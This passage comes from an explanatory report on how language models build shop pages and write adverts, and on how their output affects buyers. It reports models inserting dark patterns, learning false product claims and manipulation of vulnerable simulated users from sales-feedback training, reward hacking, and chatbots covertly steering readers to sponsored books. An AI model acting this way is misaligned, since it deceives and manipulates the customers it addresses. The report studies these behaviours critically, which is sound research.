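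A bright "Add to cart" button doesn't deceive anyone, and most designers would call it normal. Chen and colleagues counted many such buttons as dark patterns because they had asked the models to explain their designs. A model would typically justify a bright button as encouraging a "beneficial action", though the action mainly benefited the shop. These explanations are useful evidence of what a model has learnt about selling, but weaker evidence about customers, who see only the button. Under Gray and colleagues' definition, a designer's good intentions can't excuse a dark pattern, so it is odd to classify an ordinary button as one because of a model's stated aim.

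The earlier audit of 312 components shows how much a figure can depend on the definition. It labelled six features of dark patterns, including "deceptive", which meant that the design creates a false belief. Of the 115 components with a dark pattern, only five had this label, or 1.6% of all the components. In two of them, a checkout offered extras such as gift wrapping without giving a price. The 1.6% figure is probably too low, because 19 undated limited-time messages and 10 countdown timers were labelled "covert" instead. Those would mislead customers if the shop had no real deadline, but the generated components don't show whether there was one.

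Disagreement between coders is a smaller worry. In the first audit, the designers disagreed about some labels, such as whether a discount offered only to people who are cancelling treats customers unequally, and settled these cases by majority vote. In the test of corrective prompts, the three coders' chance-corrected agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged 0.82. The researchers measured partial agreement with the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of labels two coders share divided by the number that either of them used. If one coder marks a countdown and a bright button and the other marks only the countdown, the distance is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. An alpha of 0.82 shows that trained people can apply the list consistently, but they could still agree in labelling a design, such as a bright button, that no court would object to.

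Simply counting dark patterns also gives a bright button the same weight as a hidden subscription. Lin's June 2026 proposal, *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting*, suggests scoring each pattern by its potential harm. Text that shames people for refusing an offer would score 1, forced registration 3, and a free trial that turns into a paid subscription without warning 5. On this scale, a model that produces many loud banners could rank as safer than one that occasionally hides a charge.

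### Comparison with shops that people built

The 55.8% is not directly comparable with the 2019 figure from Mathur and colleagues, who found dark patterns on about 11% of shopping websites, because it is a share of individual components and theirs is a share of whole sites. Their crawler also relied on the text of product pages, so they treated their figure as a minimum. The European Commission's mystery shoppers, who looked at the screens, found dark patterns on 97% of popular websites and apps. Depending on which study is used for comparison, models look either much worse than human designers or rather better.

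Chen and colleagues conclude that models rely more on visual emphasis than people do, and less on social engineering. Interface interference made up 63% of the patterns in their audit. The counts in *Dark Patterns at Scale* add up to 1,818 instances, about four-fifths of which were messages about urgency, scarcity or other shoppers' behaviour. The crawler found 632 low-stock messages but only 25 instances of visual interference.

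Some of that difference must come from how the two groups measured dark patterns. Page text includes phrases like "only 3 left" but little about the colour of a button, while the generated components came with written reasons for their colours. A fair comparison would have the same coders label human and generated pages without knowing which was which, but neither group did this.

### From single components to whole pages

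If 52.5% of components have a dark pattern and components are independent, a page with five of them has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.475⁵) of having at least one. In the shoe-shop experiment, only six of the 20 first versions had any. That experiment used a different model and different coding, so the comparison isn't a clean test, but it is a good reason not to multiply component rates to estimate a rate for shops.

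Auditing components in isolation can exaggerate the problem. The first audit classed 41 components as restrictive because a sign-up form or pop-up had no close button, and 24 as hiding information because a sign-up form showed no terms or privacy policy. A complete website might provide these elsewhere. Isolation can also hide problems. Chen and colleagues found none of the customer endorsements that appeared 11 times in the shoe-shop pages, probably because a search box or basket on its own has no natural place for them. Their components were also static, so they could not show whether a countdown restarted at zero. The shoe-shop pages did run scripts, and some displayed a prompt when the visitor moved the mouse to close the page.

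The component figures are therefore most useful for comparing models or instructions under the same conditions. The shoe-shop pages are closer to what a small trader might publish, although there are only 20 of them.

### Why models add them

The usual explanation is that models learn from web pages, many real shops use dark patterns, and a model asked for a shop page imitates what is typical. Krauß and colleagues compare this to designers who copy whatever successful websites do. Lin adds that a model may treat such tactics as standard design because they are common in its training data.

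The evidence that models imitate human-made shops is indirect. Dark patterns appear in sales banners and membership forms, where real shops have a reason to use them, but hardly ever in search boxes. ChatGPT could also name the psychological effect behind each device. Both findings are consistent with imitation. The large share of visual emphasis is less consistent with it, unless the 2019 crawl missed emphasis in human-made shops. Chen and colleagues suggest that emphasis may also be easy to express in code. A direct test would remove pages with dark patterns from the training data and check whether the model stopped producing them, but neither group attempted this.

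The instructions in the first audit may also have encouraged imitation, because they told the model to make each component "closely resemble" one from a real shop and not to use placeholder text. The request for a sales banner mentioned "current deals" but supplied none, so a model that followed the instructions had to invent an offer. Invented offers tend to sound urgent. Traders who give a website builder a single sentence leave it to invent details in much the same way.

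There is better evidence that commercial wording matters, because Chen and colleagues changed only the stated goal. But in their first audit, which used older models, company goals raised the rate only from 36.5% to 40.4%, which could have been chance. The shoe-shop experiment also suggests that wording matters, since the pages filled with dark patterns after participants asked for more sales or sign-ups. But it had no comparison group that asked for two revisions without a business goal, so some of the increase may come from repeatedly asking a model to do more.

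Commercial wording can't be the whole explanation, because more than half of the components had a dark pattern even when the instructions gave no goal. Both explanations could apply at once if a request for sales leads the model to imitate the pushier pages in its training data. Training a model directly on sales results can also lead to deception, but neither study did this.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that models which reason at length before answering may be more prone to deceptive design, since Grok 3 Beta and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rates. Four models are too few to establish this, and they differ in many other ways. Gemini also responded best to the corrective instructions.

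### Models released in 2026

As of early December 2026, no one has published an audit of dark patterns in web pages made by models released that year. The newest models in Chen and colleagues' audit date from 2025, so its percentages may be too high or too low for the tools traders use now.

The closest evidence on recent models concerns software engineering. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When a user openly asked for help misleading others, for example by inventing test results, the models helped in 64% of cases without any promise of reward or threat. When a user asked for something impossible without requesting deception, the models recognised the problem but still presented the goal as achievable in 50% of cases. The second result is more relevant to the baker, who hasn't asked for anything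 dishonest. But the answers were engineering reports and plans, and a model that overstates what a program can do won't necessarily invent a customer review.

Researchers audit the websites that current tools produce, but for faults other than dark patterns. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026) examined 90 websites built by AI coding agents and found that every one had features that could obstruct people with disabilities, although most worked as intended. Lin's June paper proposes a similar audit for dark patterns but has no results yet. The audit would collect 600 designs from a coding agent, a visual layout generator and a website builder for beginners, using neutral, business-oriented, creative and openly manipulative prompts.

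## Deception learnt from sales feedback

Software that keeps whichever wording sells best will keep a false claim if that claim sells best, even if nobody asked for it. The claim may first have appeared because the model imitated other shops or had no stock figure. By contrast, a website builder that only copies pushy shops may add a countdown clock whether or not the clock sells anything.

### A test that picks the false page

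Suppose a model writes two pages for a shop with a full warehouse. One is honest and the other adds "only 2 left". Each page gets 10,000 visitors. The honest page makes 300 sales (3.0%) and the false page makes 360 (3.6%). The standard error of the difference is about 0.25 percentage points, so the 0.6-point gap has a z-score (the gap divided by its standard error) of about 2.4. An automatic test with the usual threshold of about 2 therefore picks the false page.

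If the shop earns a margin of €100 on each sale, the false page brings in an extra €6,000 from about 60 additional sales. To cancel that gain, refunds, lost custom or penalties would have to cost the shop about €16.70 for each of the 360 sales. Refunds alone would rarely be enough. If a return cost the shop only its margin, all 60 additional buyers would have to send the goods back. If a regulator caught one such page in a hundred, the fine would have to be €600,000 to cancel the gain on average.

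The software also needs data on these costs. Refunds may come weeks after a purchase and fines years after, so a test that ends at checkout misses both. A copywriter who knew about the full warehouse might overrule the result, but some systems don't involve a copywriter. *A Reinforcement-Learning-Enhanced LLM Framework for Automated A/B Testing in Personalized Marketing* (2025) describes software that automatically tests AI-written marketing and compares versions by click-through rate. Google's patent on replacement landing pages describes a similar process.

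Picking the version that sells best does not change the model, but a developer can also train the model on the winning versions so that it writes the same way about other products. Imitation affects a model before it receives any feedback, so researchers can isolate the effect of sales training by comparing the same model before and after.

### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) made this comparison with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote one-paragraph sales pitches for 1,024 electronics products, using descriptions from Amazon. Their instructions were to encourage people to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

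Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 customers based on film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each customer read two pitches, commented on them and had to buy one of the products. The researchers then trained the models that wrote the pitches in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the pitch that fewer customers chose and trained the model to write more like the other one. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments, which might show why a pitch had worked.

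One product was a Garmin watch case whose description did not mention silicone. The pitch written before training made no claim about the material. The pitch written after rejection fine-tuning mentioned "high-quality materials", and the one written after text feedback described "soft and flexible silicone material".

El and Zou measured misrepresentation by having GPT-4o judge pitches for another 1,024 products. Their headline result pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

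| Model and training method | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |

The 6.3% is how far Llama's share of wins exceeded an even split. Total sales could not rise, because every customer had to buy something. The 14.0% is the relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024.

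That increase is also fragile. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times, and in two of those rounds the trained and untrained versions of Llama both scored 2.54%. Qwen's increase under rejection fine-tuning was steadier, but it won hardly any more sales.

A second experiment gives better evidence. El and Zou replaced the film characters with customers described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Llama with text feedback won 57.1% of comparisons. Its misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and the rate was higher in every round after training than in any round before it. Similar training on simulated voters and social media users usually increased populist language and disinformation too, although disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell.

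### Do false claims cause the extra sales?

Even in the second experiment, the extra misrepresentation affected only about one pitch in 90. If each of those pitches had gone from an even chance of winning to a certain win, Llama's share of wins would have risen by about half a percentage point, but it rose by seven. Most of the gain must have come from pitches that GPT-4o did not flag. The results suggest that deception was mainly a by-product of sales training rather than the reason the training worked.

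GPT-4o may have missed some deception. El and Zou asked it whether a pitch recommended or excused conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive. That question is poorly suited to checking facts about a product, such as whether a watch case is made of silicone. When people checked 20 of its verdicts, they agreed with 18 and found two misleading pitches that it had passed.

A low average can also hide harm to a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learnt to manipulate them and behave properly with the rest. A model that personalises web pages has the kind of information about visitors that would let it do the same.

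Another weakness is that the simulated buyers know only what the two pitches tell them and never receive the product. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, compared simulated demand with a real experiment on 40 products and found that simulation can give implausible results. When researchers change one detail, the simulated buyer may behave as if other, unstated details had also changed.

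El and Zou also tested Llama's pitches on people. Across 925 comparisons, 38 participants chose the trained model's text 520 times (56.2%), close to the simulated result. But they only said which text would make them more likely to buy, and the test did not separate true pitches from false ones.

Some independent evidence suggests that training for profit makes models less honest. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained Qwen3-8B to bargain over goods such as rice and soap, and rewarded it only for its own profit. An AI judge scored honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness. Training the model as a seller lowered its score by up to 0.72, and training it as a buyer lowered it by 0.35. One trained seller pushed the average price above the most the buyer could afford. Much of this came from tougher offers rather than cleverer lies. Each negotiation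 was also a one-off, so buyers had no chance to avoid a seller that had cheated them before.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), by contrast, reports that in small training experiments, rewards that favoured the company did not significantly increase false claims, while training for honesty reduced them. It also presents KnownLieBench, a test of customer-service agents. The test first uses a neutral question to check that a model knows what a customer is owed, such as a refund to their card, and then gives the model a business goal that favours refusing. Unlike El and Zou's procedure, this separates deception from ignorance.

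These training experiments don't show what would happen to the most capable models. El and Zou also trained GPT-4o mini on the sales task, and it won about 58% of comparisons, but they report only its sales results. The 18 models in KnownLieBench, tested without extra training, varied widely in how often they made false claims. GPT-5.5 made none when it had only a business incentive, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in more than half of cases.

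Models given a commercial goal can deceive even without training on sales feedback. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 13 leading models told to run simulated vending-machine businesses profitably. They classed 12.6% of the 2,583 emails between the businesses as misaligned, mostly because they contained false factual claims. More profitable models were no more likely to send such emails. The emails went to rival operators, not customers, so the rate may not apply to sales pitches.

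### Adverts trained on real clicks and purchases

Advertising platforms already use this kind of feedback. Meta's Text Generation feature suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model called AdLlama to write these suggestions.

The researchers collected about seven million pairs of adverts that people had written and that differed only in their main text. They used these to train a scoring model to predict which advert in a pair had the higher click-through rate. It was right about 57% of the time on new pairs, which is only slightly better than guessing. They then adjusted AdLlama to maximise

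score − β × drift − α × length,

where drift measures how far its writing has moved from that of the earlier model, and α and β set the size of the penalties. No term in this sum measures whether the advert is true.

Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers. Advertisers given AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those given the earlier model, or roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The paper reports clicks, views and the number of adverts, but no measure of truthfulness. Its discussion of limitations mentions creativity and following the advertiser's instructions, but not accuracy.

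The researchers found that training for too long made the text irrelevant or repetitive while its score kept rising. This is called reward hacking, in which a model exploits faults in the scoring system. To deal with it, they used a second scoring model and a small comparison by people to choose a version of the model. These checks would catch bad writing but might miss a fluent false claim. The main safeguard is that advertisers, who should know their own products, must select a text before Meta shows it.

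The Chinese search company Baidu has measured something closer to truthfulness. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an advert-writing model using its predicted conversion rate as a reward, here the share of people shown an advert who click and then convert. They added one reward at a time and recorded the results at the same stage of training. The table's last column combines correctness, relevance and avoidance of risky claims, and a higher score is better.

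| What the training rewarded | Predicted conversion rate | Correctness, relevance and risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| The above, plus predicted conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| The above, plus varied wording | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| The above, plus correctness, relevance and low risk | 0.184% | 0.935 |
| The same rewards, with some penalties applied to individual words | 0.203% | 0.939 |

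Rewarding conversions more than tripled the predicted conversion rate but lowered the text's combined score. Adding the reward for correctness, relevance and low risk restored the text's quality but cut the predicted rate by about 43%, from 0.320% to 0.184%. This is the clearest evidence from a commercial system that a reward for sales can work against accuracy. However, the combined score doesn't show how much of its drop came from false statements and how much from irrelevant ones.

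A platform may still be able to improve both conversions and compliance. When Baidu used the full system on live adverts, conversions rose 9.19% compared with an older model, and the share of adverts that passed its compliance checks rose from 73% to 94%. Baidu did not report a live test of a version rewarded for conversions alone, so the sales it gave up by using the full system are only predicted.

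### When reputation restrains a seller

The usual reply is that lying is bad for business. Cheated customers ask for refunds, leave poor reviews and shop elsewhere, and a platform can demote or ban the seller. El and Zou's experiment left all of this out, since its customers never came back and couldn't return anything.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace where 30 AI merchants wrote listings for real products. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false, depending on the model, even though their instructions told them to be honest. The researchers assumed that the platform couldn't check these features and saw only complaints, some of them mistaken. After each round it lowered a merchant's reputation by

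c × (1 + 3.6r) × (D − 0.075),

where D is the complaint rate, r is the merchant's reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. There was no penalty if D was below 7.5%, which allowed for mistaken complaints. A merchant with a perfect reputation lost 4.6 times as much as one with none, because the researchers assumed that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully. KnownLieBench supports that assumption, at least for simulated customers. Among the 11 models that made the most false claims, customers who began with low trust caught 72% of them, and those who began with high trust caught 32%.

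The penalty reduced dishonest merchants' sales, while honest merchants kept all of theirs. But it barely changed what the merchants wrote. False features became less common only when, after a merchant's score fell, the software also added a note telling the model to reconsider what might have caused the drop. With a version of the note that stayed in place, the share of false features fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. Reputation can therefore protect buyers by steering them away from dishonest merchants, but an AI merchant may not connect its lost sales with its false claims unless prompted.

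The mechanism also depends on misled buyers complaining. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and the platform tolerates a complaint rate of 7.5%. If 30% of misled buyers complain, a seller can mislead 10% of buyers without a penalty, because 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5%. If only 8% of misled buyers complain, the seller can mislead about 83%.

Reputation should therefore work best against claims that buyers can check at home. Someone who orders a silicone watch case and receives a hard plastic one will notice, and can return it or leave a review. A shop could make its model's training reflect returns by counting a sale only if the buyer keeps the item past the return period. This would do little to discourage false claims such as "only 2 left", because a buyer whose kettle arrives on time and works cannot tell that there were hundreds more in the warehouse.

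## What personalised AI-written content does to buyers

A shop that trains its model on sales assumes that the model can write adverts and pages at least as persuasive as a human copywriter's. It also assumes that tailoring them to each person makes them more persuasive still.

The claims need different experiments. To test the first, researchers show similar people an advert written by a model and one written by a human. To test the second, they keep the writer the same and change only how well the text fits the reader. For example, the mattress shop could show a random half of its visitors with bad backs the page about the 100-night trial, and the other half the page about price and delivery. Results are easy to misread because an advert can be both AI-written and tailored.

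### AI-written adverts against human ones

Outside advertising, language models seem to persuade about as well as people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference in persuasiveness between models and humans was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. But the results varied a lot between studies, and most of the messages were about politics or health.

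AI may be better than people at making adverts. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed 800 Americans two adverts for an imaginary phone, one made by people and one by AI. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 wrote candidate texts, an image generator supplied the pictures, and a researcher with no training in advertising picked the version to use. Everyone in a group saw the same pair, so the study tested AI authorship, not tailoring.

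Participants preferred the AI advert to the human one 59.1% of the time. Its share was 63.0% when the adverts appealed to expert authority, 62.5% when they stressed the phone's popularity and 59.5% when they gave reasons to buy it. It was 51.5% when they stressed scarcity, a lead that could be due to chance. Participants' comments suggested that they distrusted urgency whether a human or an AI had written the advert. Each of these figures seems to rest on a single pair of adverts, so one weak human design could account for much of the AI advert's lead.

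Field tests have had similar results. NYU Stern describes research in which wholly AI-generated visual adverts had click-through rates up to 19% higher than adverts made by human experts. According to The Decoder, the field test used Google's banner advert network, and adverts in which AI had only edited a human design did much less well. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) also reports that AI-made images got more clicks than human designers' work. The system that made them also outperformed an AI model built only to make attractive pictures, so the goal a system is designed for matters.

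### When people recognise AI's work

After 800 participants had each chosen between an AI-generated advert and a human-made one, Meguellati and colleagues asked them which advert was AI-generated. Of these participants, 467 (58.4%) answered correctly. Among the 333 who answered incorrectly, 71.5% had preferred the AI advert. Those who answered correctly were almost evenly split, with 235 preferring the AI advert and 232 the human one.

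Among people who recognised the AI adverts, those adverts received a 50.3% share and human adverts 49.7%, so the two were practically tied. The researchers conclude that AI adverts do better even when people recognise them, but they compare the 50.3% with the 40.9% that human adverts received overall. This comparison is unfair because the 40.9% isn't limited to people who recognised the AI adverts.

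The gap between 71.5% and 50.3% does not show that recognising AI puts people off either, because people were asked about AI after they had chosen, and someone who liked an advert may have concluded that a person made it. To measure the effect of knowing, researchers have to tell some people beforehand, which this study did not do. The Decoder reports that in the banner research, telling consumers that an advert was AI-generated cut clicks by 31%. If that reduction applied to an advert with a 19% lead, it would get about 18% fewer clicks than the human version (1.19 × 0.69 ≈ 0.82). A trader who pays for AI adverts therefore has a commercial reason not to disclose that they are AI-generated.

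### What tailoring adds

Tailoring means finding out what a person is like and then writing something to suit them. Psychological tailoring, which fits the message to someone's personality, has received the most attention.

Meguellati and colleagues ran a separate study with 400 people. They asked GPT-3.5, now an old model, for a one-line phone advert aimed at people high in openness (roughly, a taste for new ideas) and another aimed at people high in neuroticism (a tendency to worry). They took human-written lines for the same two traits from earlier research. When participants saw all four lines together, the model's two got 51.1% of the choices and the human ones 48.9%. Every line was tailored, so this result, sometimes called parity in personalisation, can't show whether tailoring works.

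Each participant rated one line before seeing all four, and these ratings are more informative. A questionnaire later measured their personality. People high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5 after reading the model's openness line, compared with 3.69 for other people. The neuroticism line had the opposite result, with 3.77 for people high in neuroticism and 4.15 for the rest, although that difference could be due to chance. The openness result could reflect differences between the two groups rather than the line's effect, because people who like novelty may be keener on any new phone.

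The main earlier result in favour of tailoring comes from four studies of ChatGPT. Meguellati and colleagues summarise them as finding that messages tailored to people's psychological profiles outperformed unpersonalised ones. The last study made the right comparison, between a tailored advert and a generic one from the same model. People who saw the tailored advert for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more on average, but a tailored advert for trainers made no significant difference. These amounts were hypothetical, and the researchers knew each person's personality from a questionnaire, whereas a shop would usually have to guess it from data such as clicks and purchases.

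The guess about a buyer's personality is a weak point. *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies and found that the data used to make this guess predict only about 5% of the variance in personality, a correlation of √0.05, or about 0.22. If both the predictions and the trait followed a bell curve, a shop using them to sort customers into more and less extraverted halves would place about 57% correctly, compared with 50% by chance. The review also found that personality-tailored messages had negligible effects on behaviour. After allowing for flaws in the studies, it found that the effect of the whole process, from guess to purchase, was close to zero.

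A second review, *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025), is more favourable. It combined 53 experiments and found that personalised adverts generally did better than generic ones on attitudes and intentions. The two reviews are compatible because Perla and colleagues looked at personality and behaviour, while Yeo and colleagues looked at personalised advertising in general and at what people said they thought or would do. Yeo and colleagues also found that personalised adverts worked because people saw them as relevant. A shop can learn what Marta needs from her search for "mattress for bad back" without inferring anything about her personality.

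Few field experiments isolate the effect of tailoring. Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, came close by working with an Indian online brand that advertised over WhatsApp. They randomly assigned people to an AI-generated personalised video, a personalised image or a generic video, and the personalised video raised engagement by 6 to 9 percentage points. The experiment involved over 21,000 consumers, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, which also asks how long the effect will last once such videos are no longer new.

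*LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) tested adverts tailored to the search phrase instead of the person. AI-written text replaced template text for each of 10,000 keywords, and the adverts appeared 8% more often on phones and 12% more often on desktop computers. These figures measure how often the search engine showed the adverts, not how shoppers reacted to them.

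There is very little evidence on whole landing pages. For their master's thesis, *Personalising with Purpose*, Rodenbeck and Meyer (2026) showed 206 people an online pharmacy with either more or less AI personalisation. The level of personalisation had no overall effect on whether people intended to keep using the service. People found the more personalised page more useful but worried more about privacy, and the two effects were of similar strength. A notice explaining the personalisation reduced the worry. Customers may well be more sensitive about personalisation at a pharmacy than when buying something like a mattress.

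Tailoring content to a need that someone has just expressed probably helps sellers somewhat, but there is little evidence so far that tailoring it to a guessed personality changes what people buy.

### Ratings, clicks and purchases

People have to look at an advert in a survey, but they mostly don't look at adverts on real web pages. *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a week of Google banner adverts for a jelly product in April 2026. Google showed the adverts 974,423 times and got 3,578 clicks, a rate of 0.37%. The rate ranged from 0.17% among childless women aged 25 to 34 to 0.68% among mothers aged 45 to 54. The researchers point out that people ignore banners even for products that interest them. An advert that wins 59% of forced choices in a survey may therefore do no better than its rival on a busy page.

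People also click without buying, whether out of curiosity, by accident, or because the advert promised something that the landing page doesn't offer. If a new picture brings a trader 1,190 clicks instead of 1,000, the extra clicks cost €95 at €0.50 each. If none of those extra visitors buys anything, the trader is €95 worse off. Researchers and platforms still rely on clicks because purchases are much rarer. Jiang and colleagues, who trained Meta's advert-writing model on clicks, say they would have preferred to use purchases, but the data were too noisy.

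*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Donati and Sarvary, 2025) provides the best evidence on purchases, from randomised experiments with millions of users at a large cross-border online retailer. Adding generative AI to different parts of the business had effects ranging from no detectable change in sales to a 16.3% increase, depending on how good the existing method was. The gains came mainly from more visitors buying rather than from larger orders. These short-term results measure the AI's total effect, which may come partly from personalisation and partly from clearer descriptions or better search.

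### Adverts inside chatbot answers

A chatbot that recommends products can adapt its pitch as the customer talks. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time.

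Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column of the table gives the average share of those named books that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
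| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Nearly all of the effect came from the instruction to persuade, and the five models were about equally persuasive. Putting books first or using a chat format made little difference. When the chatbot tried to persuade people without a label, fewer than a quarter of them noticed any bias.

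Salvi and colleagues say the labels did not significantly reduce persuasion, but the labels could have had a useful effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. The measured drop was 5.7 points, and the published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1. Still, the labels didn't solve the problem, since over half of the people who saw them picked a sponsored book.

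The models seldom lied. They made things up only 3 percentage points more often when describing sponsored books than when describing the others. More often, they praised the sponsored books, related them to the reader's tastes, and gave the rest a flat sentence or a warning. Readers chose sponsored books most often when the model talked down the alternatives, but the link may not be causal, because the models chose their tactics to suit the conversation. The experiment also can't show how much of the 61.2% came from tailoring, because no group used a chatbot that persuaded everyone in the same words.

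In a 2025 study by Tang and colleagues, summarised by Meguellati and colleagues, people also often failed to notice personalised adverts in a chatbot's replies. When the chatbot disclosed the adverts, people trusted it less and found it more intrusive. Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses*, add that a substantial share of readers in the same study did not recognise a sponsored recommendation even when it was disclosed.

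Nobody outside the companies knows how often real users click on such adverts, because there are no public records. Turner-Smith and colleagues therefore had to train their click predictor on simulated readers. They note that when earlier researchers asked people to rate how likely they were to click, agreement was poor (0.29, where 1 is perfect).

### One calculation

Most of the effects outside chatbots are small, but a small effect can still be worth a lot to a seller. In Meta's field test, the newer model raised the click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%. If 10 million people each saw one advert, that increase would mean about 330,000 clicks instead of 310,000. If 2% of the 20,000 extra visitors bought something, the seller would gain 400 sales from a change of wording that costs almost nothing.

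Any one person's chance of clicking has risen by 0.2 percentage points, or one in 500. If the new wording put nobody off, 499 people in 500 did what they would have done anyway. Of the 330,000 who clicked, 310,000 would have clicked on the old advert too, so the new wording swayed only 6% of them, and the data don't show which ones.

The average could also hide large differences in how people responded. The total would be the same if the new wording had attracted 100,000 people and driven away 80,000 others, or if all 20,000 extra clicks had come from people in debt.

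### What buyers may gain

Some of the extra sales must be good for the buyers. People benefit if they find a suitable mattress in two minutes instead of forty, or if they find one when they would otherwise have given up. Donati and Sarvary think their results came from this kind of help, because more people bought but their baskets were no bigger. Salvi and colleagues found that people who used a chatbot enjoyed the experience more than those who used the search page, but were no more confident that the book would suit them.

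Models can also translate a page into the buyer's language, explain a contract in plainer words or describe a picture to a blind shopper. Language is a barrier on sites that sell across borders, and Donati and Sarvary list easier communication among the likely reasons for the gains they found. The accessibility benefits are still mostly potential, since every AI-built website in the audit described earlier had possible obstacles for disabled people.

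Small firms may benefit most from cheap adverts, since they can't afford an agency. In the phone experiment, a computer scientist simply picked the AI advert that looked best, and it beat the human-made ones. Jiang and colleagues likewise expect such tools to help new and inexperienced advertisers. Buyers would also benefit if this led to more sellers or lower prices, but these experiments don't test whether it does.

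### Regret, overpayment and vulnerable buyers

The book experiment came closest to measuring regret. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had created real conviction. But the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and about two-thirds of participants preferred the dollar, which suggests that most people in every group didn't much want their book.

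The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In each group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. It fell by an insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. But participants hadn't spent their own money or read any of the book. Researchers don't appear to have asked people who bought from individually tailored AI pages whether they regretted the purchase a month later.

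Overpayment is also poorly understood. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no more expensive and no worse than the others, and steering readers towards them did little harm. In practice, the firms that can afford to pay for promotion may be those with the highest margins. Measuring the harm would require comparing what people paid with the price of the best alternative they didn't see.

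The evidence is thinnest on vulnerable people. Donati and Sarvary found larger sales gains among less experienced consumers, which could mean that beginners benefit most from help or that they are the easiest to persuade. In the phone experiment, 49% of people aged 65 and over correctly picked out the AI advert, against about 72% of those aged 18 to 24. However, the younger group had only 32 people, and the paper's counts by age add up to 484 correct answers instead of 467. Age is also a poor proxy for what would matter most to a seller with bad intentions, such as debt, illness, grief or a gambling habit. Retailers could study much of this by randomly giving some customers a standard page and using records they already hold to compare returns, complaints and prices paid, including among the customers most at risk.

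## When tailoring to one person becomes deceptive

A shop with data on which visitors are tired, grieving or in debt can use it to help them or to rush them into buying. Either way, the shop is personalising the page, and every sentence on it may be true.

Deceptive personalisation is tailoring that misleads a person, or exploits their known weakness, to secure a commercial decision, such as buying, staying subscribed or not pursuing a refund. Tailoring misleads people if it gives them a false belief that matters to the decision, or protects one they already hold. A weakness is a tendency that leads people into choices they would reject if they had more time or were thinking more clearly, such as panicking at deadlines or giving up on long forms. It is known if the system has recorded or predicted it and uses it to select content, even if no employee has seen the prediction. The term is slightly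 too narrow, because a shop can exploit a weakness without deceiving anyone.

### What the definition leaves out

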